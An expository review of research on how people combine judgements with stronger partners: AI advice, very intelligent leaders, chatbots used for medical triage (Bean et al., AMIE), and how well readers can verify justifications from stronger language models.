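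The score on the birds may have been higher because people and AI tend to fail on different pictures. The formula assumes that their errors are independent. If a person does well on exactly the pictures the AI gets wrong, and knows which those are, the pair can do better than the formula predicts even with full sharing of evidence.

The model also predicts a gain or a loss from the ratio of the partners' sensitivities, regardless of which partner is the human. Yet in the 2024 data, human-AI combinations gained on average when the person was stronger and lost when the AI was. The gaps may have been larger when the AI was stronger, which would fit the model, but the averages do not show this. A simpler explanation is that the person nearly always made the final decision. In Bahrami's experiments, both partners could argue and either could concede, whereas most of these AI systems gave a recommendation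 and left the decision to the user.

Confidence also seems to matter less than the model requires. Bahrami's pairs gained nothing unless they could tell each other how sure they were. In the AI experiments, combinations lost 0.12 when people saw the AI's confidence and 0.29 when they didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people adopt the AI's confidence as their own. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence follows the AI's much more closely in a joint decision than it did initially. A person who has adopted the AI's confidence no longer contributes an independent estimate, so the pair loses the benefit of combining two.

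### Deferring to the stronger party

A person can avoid the loss by always accepting a stronger AI's answer. On the hotel reviews, this would have raised accuracy from 69 to 73 per cent, but nobody would have corrected the AI's mistakes on the other 27 per cent. People may have been catching some of these. If they corrected 6 in every 100 reviews, for example, they must also have wrongly overruled the AI on 10 to end up 4 points behind it.

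Whether those 6 corrections are worth 10 new errors depends on how serious each mistake is. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in medicine or bail decisions, a person who prevents a few disastrous errors may be worth including even if average accuracy falls. Their meta-analysis mostly measures average performance, so it cannot show how often this happens.

People can also stop checking without deciding to. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists reading mammograms received wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent, though experienced radiologists were affected less. In another experiment, recruiters with a better AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one.

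One way to keep the check is to collect the person's answer before they see the AI's, and combine the two by a fixed rule. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues that combining independent judgements this way is more accurate than giving people AI advice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems did better than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI systems made different errors.

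Even under an ideal rule, a much weaker partner adds little. If the AI's sensitivity is 2 and the person's is 0.2, fully sharing their evidence gives 2.01, an improvement of half a per cent. That calculation treats every error as random. A person who is worse at reading scans overall may still spot an error that the AI makes consistently, such as mistaking a watermark on a scan for a symptom.

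## Leaders who are more intelligent than their groups

According to a popular claim, two people whose IQs differ by more than 30 points cannot really communicate. IQ is an intelligence test score with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of about 15, so someone 30 points above average scores higher than about 98 per cent of people.

The 30-point figure seems to come from Leta Hollingworth, an American psychologist who studied gifted children in New York. In *Children Above 180 IQ Stanford-Binet*, published after her death, Hollingworth (1942) discussed leadership among schoolchildren and wrote that a leadership pattern will not form, or will break up, when the leader's IQ is more than about 30 points above the group's. She cited "observation of children" but did not say how many groups or leaders she had observed.

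Hollingworth's best case is a nine-year-old called J., with an IQ of 190. In her earlier book *Gifted Children*, she reports that J. lived almost apart from the other children in an ordinary fifth-grade class, who never elected him to anything. He then moved to a special class with an average IQ of 164. Within the school year, his new classmates made him editor of the class paper and classroom monitor, and later they chose him as captain for a spelling match.

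J. was the same boy in both classes, so his classmates must have mattered, but the classes differed in several ways. Children in the first class did not know words he used, such as "reciprocal" and "capitulate", and tag bored him. In the second class, sharing a vocabulary and interests with his classmates may have helped him as much as their ability to follow his reasoning.

Age also complicates the comparison. A child's IQ at that time was mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so J. had a mental age of about 17. He was about seven years of development ahead of an average ten-year-old, a gap with no equivalent between adults. Gifted children were also often the youngest and smallest in their class, and Hollingworth noticed that boys in long trousers disliked following a boy in short ones.

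She also recorded exceptions. An eleven-year-old with an IQ near 180 stood for class president at a high school where his classmates were about sixteen. When a speaker objected to a president in knee pants, the boy pointed to a portrait of George Washington and reminded everyone that Washington had worn them too, and he won easily. Another child with an IQ above 180 organised a group that averaged 125, a gap of at least 55 points.

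Her limit also varied. In the earlier book, she wrote that the leader of an average group was likely to have an IQ of 115 to 130, and that someone above 160 had very little chance of leading one. She later wrote that children between 125 and 155 could win the confidence of many of their peers. She had found only twelve children at or above 180 in 23 years, and she did not test how much other children understood of what those twelve said. The 30-point limit is an experienced observer's rule of thumb about children, and is weak evidence for any limit on communication between adults.

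### How extra intelligence could cost influence

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton gave the idea a mathematical form in 1985. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, explain his theory and test it. In the version that matters here, a leader's influence depends on two shares of the group. One is the people who are less intelligent than she is but close enough to follow her, which Simonton took to mean within about one standard deviation. The other is the people who are more intelligent than she is and can pick holes in what she says. Her influence is the first share minus the second:

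influence = [Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)]

Here *z* is the leader's distance above the group's average in standard deviations, and Φ(*z*) is the share of the group below that point on a normal curve. For a group with an average IQ of 100, the formula gives:

| Leader's IQ | Less intelligent and able to follow | More intelligent | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 108 | 38% | 30% | +9 |
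| 115 | 34% | 16% | +18 |
| 118 | 31% | 12% | +19 |
| 130 | 14% | 2% | +11 |
| 145 | 2% | 0% | +2 |

(The last column uses unrounded shares.)

The peak arises because a small rise in the leader's intelligence both gains and loses her followers. She overtakes a few people who were just ahead of her, and each counts twice because she loses a critic and gains a follower. She also loses a few people at the bottom of her range, who can no longer understand her. These effects balance when she loses twice as many people as she overtakes. If φ is the height of the normal curve, that happens where 2φ(*z*) = φ(*z* − 1), which gives *z* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.19. The ideal leader is therefore about 18 points above her group's average.

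Without the critics, influence would peak at an intelligence only half a standard deviation above the average. If everyone could understand everyone else, influence would level off at high intelligence but never fall.

The position of the peak is weak evidence of how large a gap people can follow. If they could follow someone up to *r* standard deviations above them, the peak would be at *r*/2 + (ln 2)/*r*. Doubling the limit from 15 points to 30 moves the peak up by only about two points, so researchers could find the peak exactly where Simonton put it and still be unable to tell which limit was correct.

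The theory also assumes that leaders do not simplify their language, because Simonton thought that doing so could seem condescending to some members of the group and unsophisticated to others. Yet the experts on New York in Isaacs and Clark's study adjusted their wording for novices almost at once. A manager can do the same when talking to one person, but has less room to adjust when addressing a mixed group.

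### Testing the theory on managers

Antonakis and colleagues studied 379 middle managers in 30 countries, most of them at seven multinational companies. For practical reasons, only 171 took the intelligence test, the 12-minute Wonderlic Personnel Test. An average of nearly eight people rated each manager anonymously. Most raters were subordinates, and the rest were peers and the manager's own boss. The companies' human resources offices supplied the raters' names, so managers could not choose who rated them.

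The researchers then fitted a curve to the ratings:

rating = *a* + *b* × IQ + *c* × IQ²

They also adjusted for personality, age, sex, company, country and year. If *c* is negative, the curve rises and then falls, peaking at −*b*/(2*c*). They found such a curve for eight of ten kinds of effective leadership, although one of the eight passed only a lenient test of significance. The average peak was at an IQ of 120.

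They had predicted 124 by adding 18 to an assumed average IQ of 106 for the managers' staff. The difference was within the margin of error. A second prediction, that ratings of ineffective leadership would follow the opposite curve, failed.

Few managers had IQs beyond the peak of the fitted curve. Their average IQ was about 111, with a standard deviation of about 12. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 38 of the 171 managers were above 120 and about 14 were above 128, where the fitted curve falls steeply. Only three or four would have been more than 30 points above the assumed average of their staff, so the study has very little data on the gap that Hollingworth wrote about. A curve of this type also has to fall as steeply as it rises, so it could show a decline even if ratings actually levelled off after 120.

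More seriously, nobody tested the staff. The average of 106 came from the test publisher's figures for clerks and office workers, so the study measured the managers' intelligence but assumed the gap between them and their staff. The theory is also flexible enough to fit different results. Simonton expected a smaller ideal gap in groups that care more about emotional support than about tasks. Antonakis and his co-authors suggest this as one reason why the peak was below 124, but it could also explain a peak at 115.

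### Other explanations for the decline

Even if the decline is real, staff may have understood their most intelligent managers but disliked them. Antonakis and colleagues mention that a very intelligent leader may seem aloof or too unlike the group, which requires no failure of understanding. They adjusted for personality, but the managers had described their own personalities, and people are not always good judges of how aloof they seem.

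Envy could also explain the managers' ratings. Hollingworth knew of teachers who wanted to humble gifted children. If envy or rivalry is the cause, the decline might be steepest in ratings from peers competing for the same promotions, whereas if incomprehension is the cause, it should be steepest in ratings from the least intelligent subordinates. The study cannot separate these explanations because it averaged all of a manager's ratings.

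The decline differed between kinds of leadership, which hints at its cause. If the cause were incomprehension, ratings should fall most on "inspirational motivation", the scale closest to conveying a vision. But the decline on that scale was among the weakest, and at an IQ of 128 it was not statistically significant. The decline was about twice as steep on the scale that covers pride and respect, which fits dislike or envy better. However, it was just as steep on the scale for how well managers monitored their organisation's surroundings, which fits neither explanation especially well.

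Restricting a sample to middle managers can distort the result in two ways. Antonakis and colleagues point out that a narrow range of scores usually makes a curve harder to detect, so the true effect could be larger. But promotion could also create a decline at high levels of intelligence. If companies move managers who are brilliant and good with people into top jobs, the brilliant ones left in the middle will be worse with people than average. The paper cites research showing that people in the top 1 per cent for intelligence are over-represented among Fortune 500 chief executives, which is consistent with this.

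The raters also judged behaviour, and nobody measured results. The University of Lausanne quotes Antonakis as saying that a very high IQ should be less of a problem in strategic roles, where people judge leaders mainly on their performance. Among US presidents, estimated intelligence correlates at 0.55 with historians' ratings of performance, but the brightest tended to win office by the narrowest margins.

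None of the studies discussed here measured comprehension across a very large gap in intelligence. That would require testing the intelligence of two people, having one explain to the other something that was new to both, and then checking what the listener understood. Hollingworth instead observed who became popular, and Antonakis and his co-authors asked who seemed to lead well.

### Recognising someone better than oneself

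A group may also fail to follow its most capable member because it cannot tell who that is. The psychologist David Dunning calls this the predicament of the flawed evaluator. He argues that people often fail to recognise high competence or even genius in others because they have to judge others' knowledge using their own incomplete knowledge. His chapter *Dunning Kruger Effect* describes a double burden on poor performers, whose lack of knowledge leads them to make mistakes and stops them from noticing when others choose more wisely.

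Suppose Maya gets six answers right on a ten-question test, then marks three colleagues' papers using her own answers as the key. This should make worse performers easier to spot than better ones.

| Colleague | True score | Maya's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Got three of Maya's six right, and made different mistakes from hers on the rest | 3 | 3 |
| Gave exactly the same answers as Maya | 6 | 10 |
| Got everything right | 10 | 6 |

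Maya judges the weakest colleague correctly because she knows the answers he missed. But she marks the best colleague down on the four questions he got right and she got wrong, so she ranks him below the colleague who shares all her mistakes. If she knew she had guessed on those four questions, she could give him the benefit of the doubt.

The example assumes that Maya cannot learn from a better answer when she sees one, but with some problems she can. The solution to a puzzle may be obvious once someone shows it to her, and then she will recognise a better solver immediately. Her difficulty is greatest when a right answer and a wrong one look equally plausible, as two diagnoses or two business strategies might.

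People with higher general intelligence also seem to judge others more accurately. According to *Nonlinear Relationship Between Rating Accuracy and IQ*, a thesis on how employers assess candidates, studies consistently find that a rater's intelligence is the strongest predictor of accurate ratings. If so, the people furthest below a leader in intelligence may be the least reliable judges of her, even if they understand everything she says.

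### Choosing between rival experts

A person who cannot judge an answer directly may still have evidence about who is more likely to be right. For a novice choosing between two experts who disagree, Goldman considered five kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead:

| Evidence | How it can mislead a novice |
|---|---|
| The arguments the two experts give | The better speaker may have the worse case |
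| Agreement from other experts | The others may have copied one of the two |
| Other experts' assessments of the two, including qualifications | The assessors may be poor judges themselves |
| The experts' interests and biases | An unbiased expert can still be wrong |
| The experts' past records | The novice may be unable to tell which past answers were right |

A novice who cannot follow two experts' arguments might still notice that only one of them answers every objection. Goldman thought this could be a reasonable, though indirect, sign of expertise. AI researchers have tested something similar by asking lay judges to choose between models that argue for opposite answers.

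Counting how many experts agree is useful only if they reached their views at least partly on their own. Suppose a driver thinks the crank sensor and the battery are equally likely to be at fault. If a mechanic who is right 80 per cent of the time on such questions blames the sensor, the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of the sensor. If a second, equally good mechanic examines the car separately and agrees, the odds rise to 16 to 1. If the second mechanic always repeats what the first one says, the odds stay at 4 to 1, because he would have agreed whether the first was right or wrong.

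Goldman was most hopeful about judging experts by their past records. A novice cannot check an astronomer's calculation of when an eclipse will occur, but he can see whether it occurs on the predicted date. Staff who cannot follow a manager's reasoning can likewise see whether her sales forecasts were right, although it would take several forecasts to rule out luck.

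## Patients asking doctors and chatbots about symptoms

A patient knows better than her doctor how she feels, but she may not know which of her symptoms matter. She can spend five minutes describing a headache without mentioning that it began in an instant, which may be the most important fact about it. Doctors learn to take a history by asking questions meant to bring out such facts. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites research on how experts in various fields talk to laypeople. The experts ask for missing details, find out what the person is ultimately trying to achieve, and reframe questions that rest on a false assumption.

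Patients can also misunderstand the doctor's answer. A doctor who says a scan was negative means that it found nothing, but the patient may take it as bad news. She may not notice the ambiguity because she uses such words every day, and the patient's nod, like a student's "yes" to a tutor, is weak evidence that he understood. One remedy is teach-back, in which the doctor asks the patient to restate the advice in his own words. If he says he will take two tablets whenever it hurts, and she meant two a day at most, she can correct him before he leaves. Teach-back checks whether the patient understood the advice, but not whether the advice is right, and it won't bring out a symptom he never mentioned.

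People who take their symptoms to a chatbot have to decide for themselves what to type, unless the chatbot asks.

### Ten scenarios and three chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best of five courses of action for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate.

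Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios. For each one, they chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what was worth mentioning.

Three groups used chatbots, one based on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers counted a response as identifying a relevant condition if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list, even if it also named wrong ones. They also gave each model the full scenarios with no user involved.

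| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named a relevant condition in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model chose the right action when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
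| User chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

### Where the right answers got lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases when they had the full scenario, but in only about 69 per cent of conversations with users. The models evidently did not get all the information they needed from users. Users then named a relevant condition in under 34.5 per cent of their final answers, so they took up at most about half of the chatbots' correct suggestions. The true share may have been lower, since some users could have thought of the right condition themselves.

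The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47 per cent of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

Chatbot users had to choose among suggestions that were mostly wrong. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Under the scoring rule, a user who copied out every suggestion would have been right in 66 to 73 per cent of cases, well above the control group's rate. But a list that includes both migraine and brain haemorrhage is of little use to a person with a bad headache who can't tell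 which to act on.

Command R+ performed worst when tested alone, but relevant conditions came up most often in its conversations. Yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions. The differences between the models' conversations may be due to chance, but they give no sign that users are better informed when the model performs better alone.

The models alone chose the right action in only 56.3 per cent of cases, so they had less correct advice to pass on. Participants chose correctly in about 43 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and chatbot users did not differ significantly from the control group. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgently the patient needed care.

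Users did not necessarily notice that the chatbot had failed to help. Bean and colleagues found that people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend such models to friends and family for medical purposes.

### What users left out

To find out why information went missing, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of these users added symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One user with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which might have pointed to gallstones.

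Another pair of conversations shows how much a single detail can matter. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also said the headache had come on suddenly. The model correctly advised that person to seek emergency care, but it told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues present this as an example of a model responding inconsistently to similar messages. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, focuses on the missing detail and argues that doctors, lawyers and plumbers all have to learn what to ask people outside their field. Both readings are partly right. A sudden start is a warning sign of bleeding on the brain, and a layperson may easily leave it out. But a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, so the other user had said enough to justify urgent advice, or at least a question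 about how the headache began.

Some users also asked questions that narrowed the answer, such as whether their symptoms could be related to stress. Such a question encourages the chatbot to discuss only stress. Two users explained their decisions partly by how human the chatbot seemed, and one said it had sounded confident. The driver similarly judged his mechanic by her manner.

Other users were more resourceful. One seems to have held back some information on purpose and used it later to check the conditions the model had suggested. In the scenario about renal colic, the pain caused by kidney stones, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, but another user steered the conversation back and reached the right conclusion. So people without medical training can sometimes repair a conversation, as the pairs sorting postcards did, if they notice that something has gone wrong.

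The models made mistakes that had little to do with what users left out. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation. Thirty conversations can show that all these problems occur, but are too few to estimate how much each contributed to the overall loss.

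### Exams and simulated patients

Developers often test medical models on exam questions, which are much cheaper than trials with people. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical licensing questions about the conditions in their scenarios and found that the scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results. In several cases, a model answered more than 80 per cent of the questions on a topic correctly, but fewer than 20 per cent of its users got the matching scenario right.

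An exam question is written after someone has decided which facts matter and put them into words. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's first attempt to describe a problem and a finished case of this kind. In Taylor's terms, exam questions start from the formal statement, whereas a worried person may have only a vague sense that something is wrong. A model can miss a warning sign or give false reassurance at that stage, and a test that starts later won't detect the error.

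Having a second language model play the patient is cheaper than recruiting real users. Bean and colleagues gave GPT-4o the scenarios, told it that it had no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 57.3 per cent, both well above the rates for human users.

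The simulated patients also poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. When the task was choosing an action, a scenario that was 10 points easier for simulated patients using GPT-4o was only about 3 points easier for real ones. When the task was naming conditions, difficulty for simulated patients had no relationship to difficulty for real ones. The simulated patients also varied far less than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either every time or never.

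One likely reason is that a model's medical knowledge is hard to suppress. Language models told to act as weak students still answered exam questions almost as well as they did without that instruction. Similarly, a model told to play a patient with no medical knowledge may still mention that a headache was sudden because that detail matters for diagnosis.

### How far the capability gap explains the failures

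Users did not know what to mention and could not tell which suggestion was right, plausibly because they lacked medical knowledge. People with more training can do much better with a language model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students in which those who used a model gave the correct top diagnosis in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without one. The students were well into their medical training, so they knew far more than Bean's participants about which findings matter. But the cases and tasks also differed, so comparing the two studies does not show how much difference training made.

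A capability gap cannot be the whole explanation, because the control group faced one too. Its members were also from the general public, and the people who write medical websites know far more than their readers, yet this group named relevant conditions more often than the chatbot users did. Websites may have helped because a page about headaches can list warning signs, including some the reader would not have thought to mention, and she can compare them with her own symptoms. An empty chat box does not give her such a list. This would account for the difference, but the study did not test it.

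Results from simulated patients also suggest that some of the loss comes from conversation itself. When GPT-4o played the patient, it had all the facts and plenty of medical knowledge, but the share of cases in which a relevant condition was identified still fell from 94.9 to 60.7 per cent. Its instructions to use plain language and write short messages may have caused part of this fall.

Medical training does not guarantee that people use a model well. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with a language model solved diagnosis problems only marginally better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions with help from a model. Their invitations did not mention that some of its answers or citations were wrong.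 The physicians were more accurate overall with the model, but they also relied on it when it was wrong.

In a summary on their website, Bean and colleagues put most of the blame on the chatbots. They say that chatbots give inaccurate and inconsistent answers and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The results support this advice for naming conditions but not for deciding what to do, which people did about as well with chatbots as without them.

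The step-by-step figures show how much each remedy could achieve. Perfect medical knowledge could have raised the first figure for naming conditions by only about 5 points, from 94.9 to 100 per cent. Better questions during the conversation could have recovered up to 26 points, and a clearer final recommendation could have recovered much of what users then failed to carry over. When choosing an action, however, the models were wrong in 44 per cent of cases even when given every fact, so better medical judgement would have helped considerably.

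### Newer systems and the questions they ask

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were old when the study appeared in February 2026, and current models know more and reason better. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical exams, but think it is unclear whether their users will benefit.

According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32 per cent of American adults in a 2026 poll had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. *CARE-Bench* also cites a test in which Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended too little care in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8 per cent of cases that people could have managed at home. The researchers wrote the cases themselves, so patients' omissions cannot explain these errors, but the way the researchers posed the questions might. *Evaluation format, not only model capability,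 shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that some failures of this kind depend on the form of the test.

A model may also make better decisions if it follows a doctor's or nurse's sequence of questions. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a system for telephone triage, in which a nurse decides how urgently a caller needs care. Models that judged the cases directly were right 47 per cent of the time and often recommended more care than necessary. In the new system, a model selected the guideline that nurses would use and went through its questions in order, and the first "yes" determined the recommendation. This system was right 95 per cent of the time. But it worked from short intake notes, so someone had already turned the caller's complaint into a usable description.

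Chatbots can also ask patients such questions, but they often don't. Sayres and colleagues, at Google, had 130 people discuss their own health questions with two chatbots. One, an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked no question in its first reply in 90 per cent of conversations. The other, which the researchers had trained to seek missing details, asked a specific question in its first reply in 88 per cent. People found this second chatbot more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference for which to use in future.

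In earlier interviews, only one of ten participants directly answered questions that appeared among long answers, and another took them for rhetorical questions. The final version therefore displayed the answer in a separate column. *CARE-Bench* describes a similar problem with a chatbot that advised a dizzy user and put the important question at the end of its reply. Sayres and colleagues measured satisfaction, not accuracy, and people can feel well informed by an explanation that has misled them.

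The most thorough test of a system that leads the questioning is Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. Patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE, a Google system based on Gemini 2.5, up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE proceeded as follows:

1. It asked for basic details and the main complaint.
2. It chose further questions according to the diagnoses it was considering and the facts it still lacked.
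3. It summarised what it had understood and invited the patient to correct it.
4. It presented possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with a doctor.
5. It checked whether the patient had understood and answered any remaining questions.

In the third step, the explainer restates what the patient said, which is teach-back in reverse. This gives the patient a chance to notice mistakes, though a missing symptom is still easy to overlook.

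AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90 per cent of the 98 patients in the analysis. The final diagnosis was among its top three for 75 per cent of patients and was its first choice for 56 per cent. Physicians rated AMIE's diagnoses and management plans about as highly overall as the clinic staff's, without knowing which were which, but found the staff's plans more practical and cost-effective.

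These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's performance. The clinic's staff received AMIE's list of diagnoses before the appointment, which could have influenced their own conclusions, and 52 of the 98 final diagnoses were not based on a diagnostic test. The clinic had also ruled out emergencies beforehand. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons, but supervisors stepped in three times with a comment or correction. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports up to six such interventions. The study, which later appeared in *The Lancet*, had no comparison group of patients who did not use AMIE.

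The study also did not test whether patients could use AMIE's answers on their own. Someone who has to choose from seven possible diagnoses faces the same difficulty as Bean's participants, but these patients had a doctor to choose for them. Two other people had to leave the study partway through their chats because they wanted to discuss something other than the recorded reason for their visit, a mismatch familiar to Taylor's librarians. One wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related matter and the other a mental health concern.

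Developers can teach people how to use a chatbot instead of changing it. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 2,113 people in China consulted a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini. Half first had access to short lessons, including videos of 30 seconds or less, on how to start a consultation, manage its length and get the content they wanted. Assessors read the conversations without knowing who had taken the lessons. On average, they rated awareness of health needs at 2.95 for people with access to the lessons and 2.34 for the others. People aged 40 and over gained twice as much as younger people. The results suggest that a few minutes of instruction can help people explain their problem to a chatbot, even if they learn no medicine, but the trial did not measure whether they then made better decisions about their care.

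## Readers checking the reasoning of stronger models

A language model usually gives reasons for its answer, and someone who cannot check the answer directly may look for a mistake in the reasons. A driver who knows nothing about crank sensors might still notice if his mechanic contradicted herself. If better models also explained themselves better, their remaining mistakes would become easier to find, and a large capability gap would do less harm. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the opposite often happens, although neither settles the question.

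An explanation can be convincing without being useful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls an explanation plausible if people find it coherent, and useful if it helps them do something, such as decide whether to rely on the answer. Whether it reflects how the model reached the answer is a separate matter. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, cite research by Steyvers and others in which explanations made people more confident in wrong answers without adding any information. They also cite Fok and Weld, who argue that explaining an AI system's answers rarely helps people and the system do better together, because explanations seldom let people check the answer. Readers of plain-language health articles became similarly overconfident.

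### Scoring a justification

Zhu and colleagues wanted to measure verifiability, which is how far a justification helps a reader tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Counting how often readers judge correctly is not enough, because if a model gets 90 per cent of questions right, a reader who accepts every answer will judge 90 per cent of them correctly without reading any of the reasoning.

Their measure, balanced verifiability, uses two judgements of each answer, one made from the question and answer alone and one made with the justification as well. The answers fall into four groups, depending on whether the answer is right and whether the judgement without the justification was correct. If *v*₁ to *v*₄ are the shares of correct judgements that readers make with the justification in each group, then:

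balanced verifiability = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄) / 4

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and two readers judge them with the justifications.

| Group | Answers | Judged correctly by a reader who accepts everything | Judged correctly by a careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and accepted without the justification | 80 | 80 (100%) | 76 (95%) |
| Right, but rejected without it | 10 | 10 (100%) | 8 (80%) |
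| Wrong, and rejected without it | 4 | 0 (0%) | 3 (75%) |
| Wrong, but accepted without it | 6 | 0 (0%) | 3 (50%) |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Balanced verifiability | | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Both readers judge 90 of the 100 answers correctly. The first accepts every answer, so she catches none of the ten wrong ones and scores 0.5, the same as someone who tosses a coin. The second catches six of the wrong answers but also rejects six right ones.

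### Accurate models with convincing mistakes

Zhu and colleagues tested seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and three sets of factual questions. Human judgements are expensive, so three small commercial models did most of the reading. The results below are for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The last two columns show the share of wrong answers that readers rejected after seeing the justification.

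| Model | Accuracy | Balanced verifiability | Wrong answers that readers had already rejected without the justification | Wrong answers that readers had accepted without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 56.3% | 0.654 | 84.4% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.4% | 0.629 | 65.7% | 32.9% |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.648 | 83.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 0.639 | 56.8% | 42.6% |
| Grok-4 | 71.6% | 0.539 | 19.8% | 7.3% |
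| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.1% | 0.590 | 35.3% | 16.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 0.563 | 27.5% | 5.2% |

When readers had rejected a wrong answer from DeepSeek-V3, they reversed their verdict almost three times in four after seeing its justification. With OLMo2, they did so about one time in six. The justifications may not have caused all of these reversals, because readers could reason briefly before judging a bare answer but had to judge a justified one immediately. That was true for every model, so it does not obviously explain why the reversal rates differ.

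The seven models' rankings by accuracy and by balanced verifiability were negatively correlated on all five sets of questions, from −0.37 on MATH500, a set of competition problems, to −0.79 on MMLU. Seven models are too few for much confidence in any one of these figures. Llama 4 Maverick was a clear exception on MATH500, where it answered 90 per cent of the problems correctly and had the highest verifiability, at 0.833. All seven models are also older than the leading models of late 2026.

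A stronger model can still serve people better than a weaker one despite a low score. Someone who accepts everything DeepSeek-V3 answers on MMLU will be right 83 per cent of the time. After reading its justifications, readers also accepted 93 per cent of the right answers they had rejected, compared with 41 per cent for OLMo2. The stronger model's reasoning made readers more willing to accept its answers, whether right or wrong. This suits a user who wants a good answer on average, but it gives little help to an overseer who has to find the 17 per cent that are wrong.

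Preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and adjust it towards the preferred one, had a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues compared two models just before and just after this stage, on four sets of questions. Readers caught a smaller share of wrong answers afterwards in 14 of 16 comparisons. For example, readers had accepted some of Tulu's wrong answers to grade-school mathematics problems when they saw no justification. With the justification, they caught 72 per cent of such answers before preference training and 60 per cent after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent writing removes clues to a mistake. But overall verifiability rose in six of eight cases and fell in only two, because readers also accepted more right answers.

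### Nineteen students

Zhu and colleagues also tested people. They chose 40 answers to MATH500 problems, ten from each of the four groups, so half were wrong. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed an entry test each judged eight answers without a justification and eight others with one. They had about three minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper.

The students were right 83.6 per cent of the time without justifications and 80.9 per cent with them. This difference of about four judgements in 152 suggests that the justifications helped very little, but it is no evidence that they did harm. One likely reason they helped so little is that the students could usually work out the answer themselves.

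The small reader models gained much more. When they had to judge immediately, they judged 55 per cent of the same answers correctly without justifications and 85 per cent with them. A justification can therefore be very useful to a reader who could not otherwise judge the answer. The study did not test whether people in that position gain as much, or whether a stronger model's justifications help them less.

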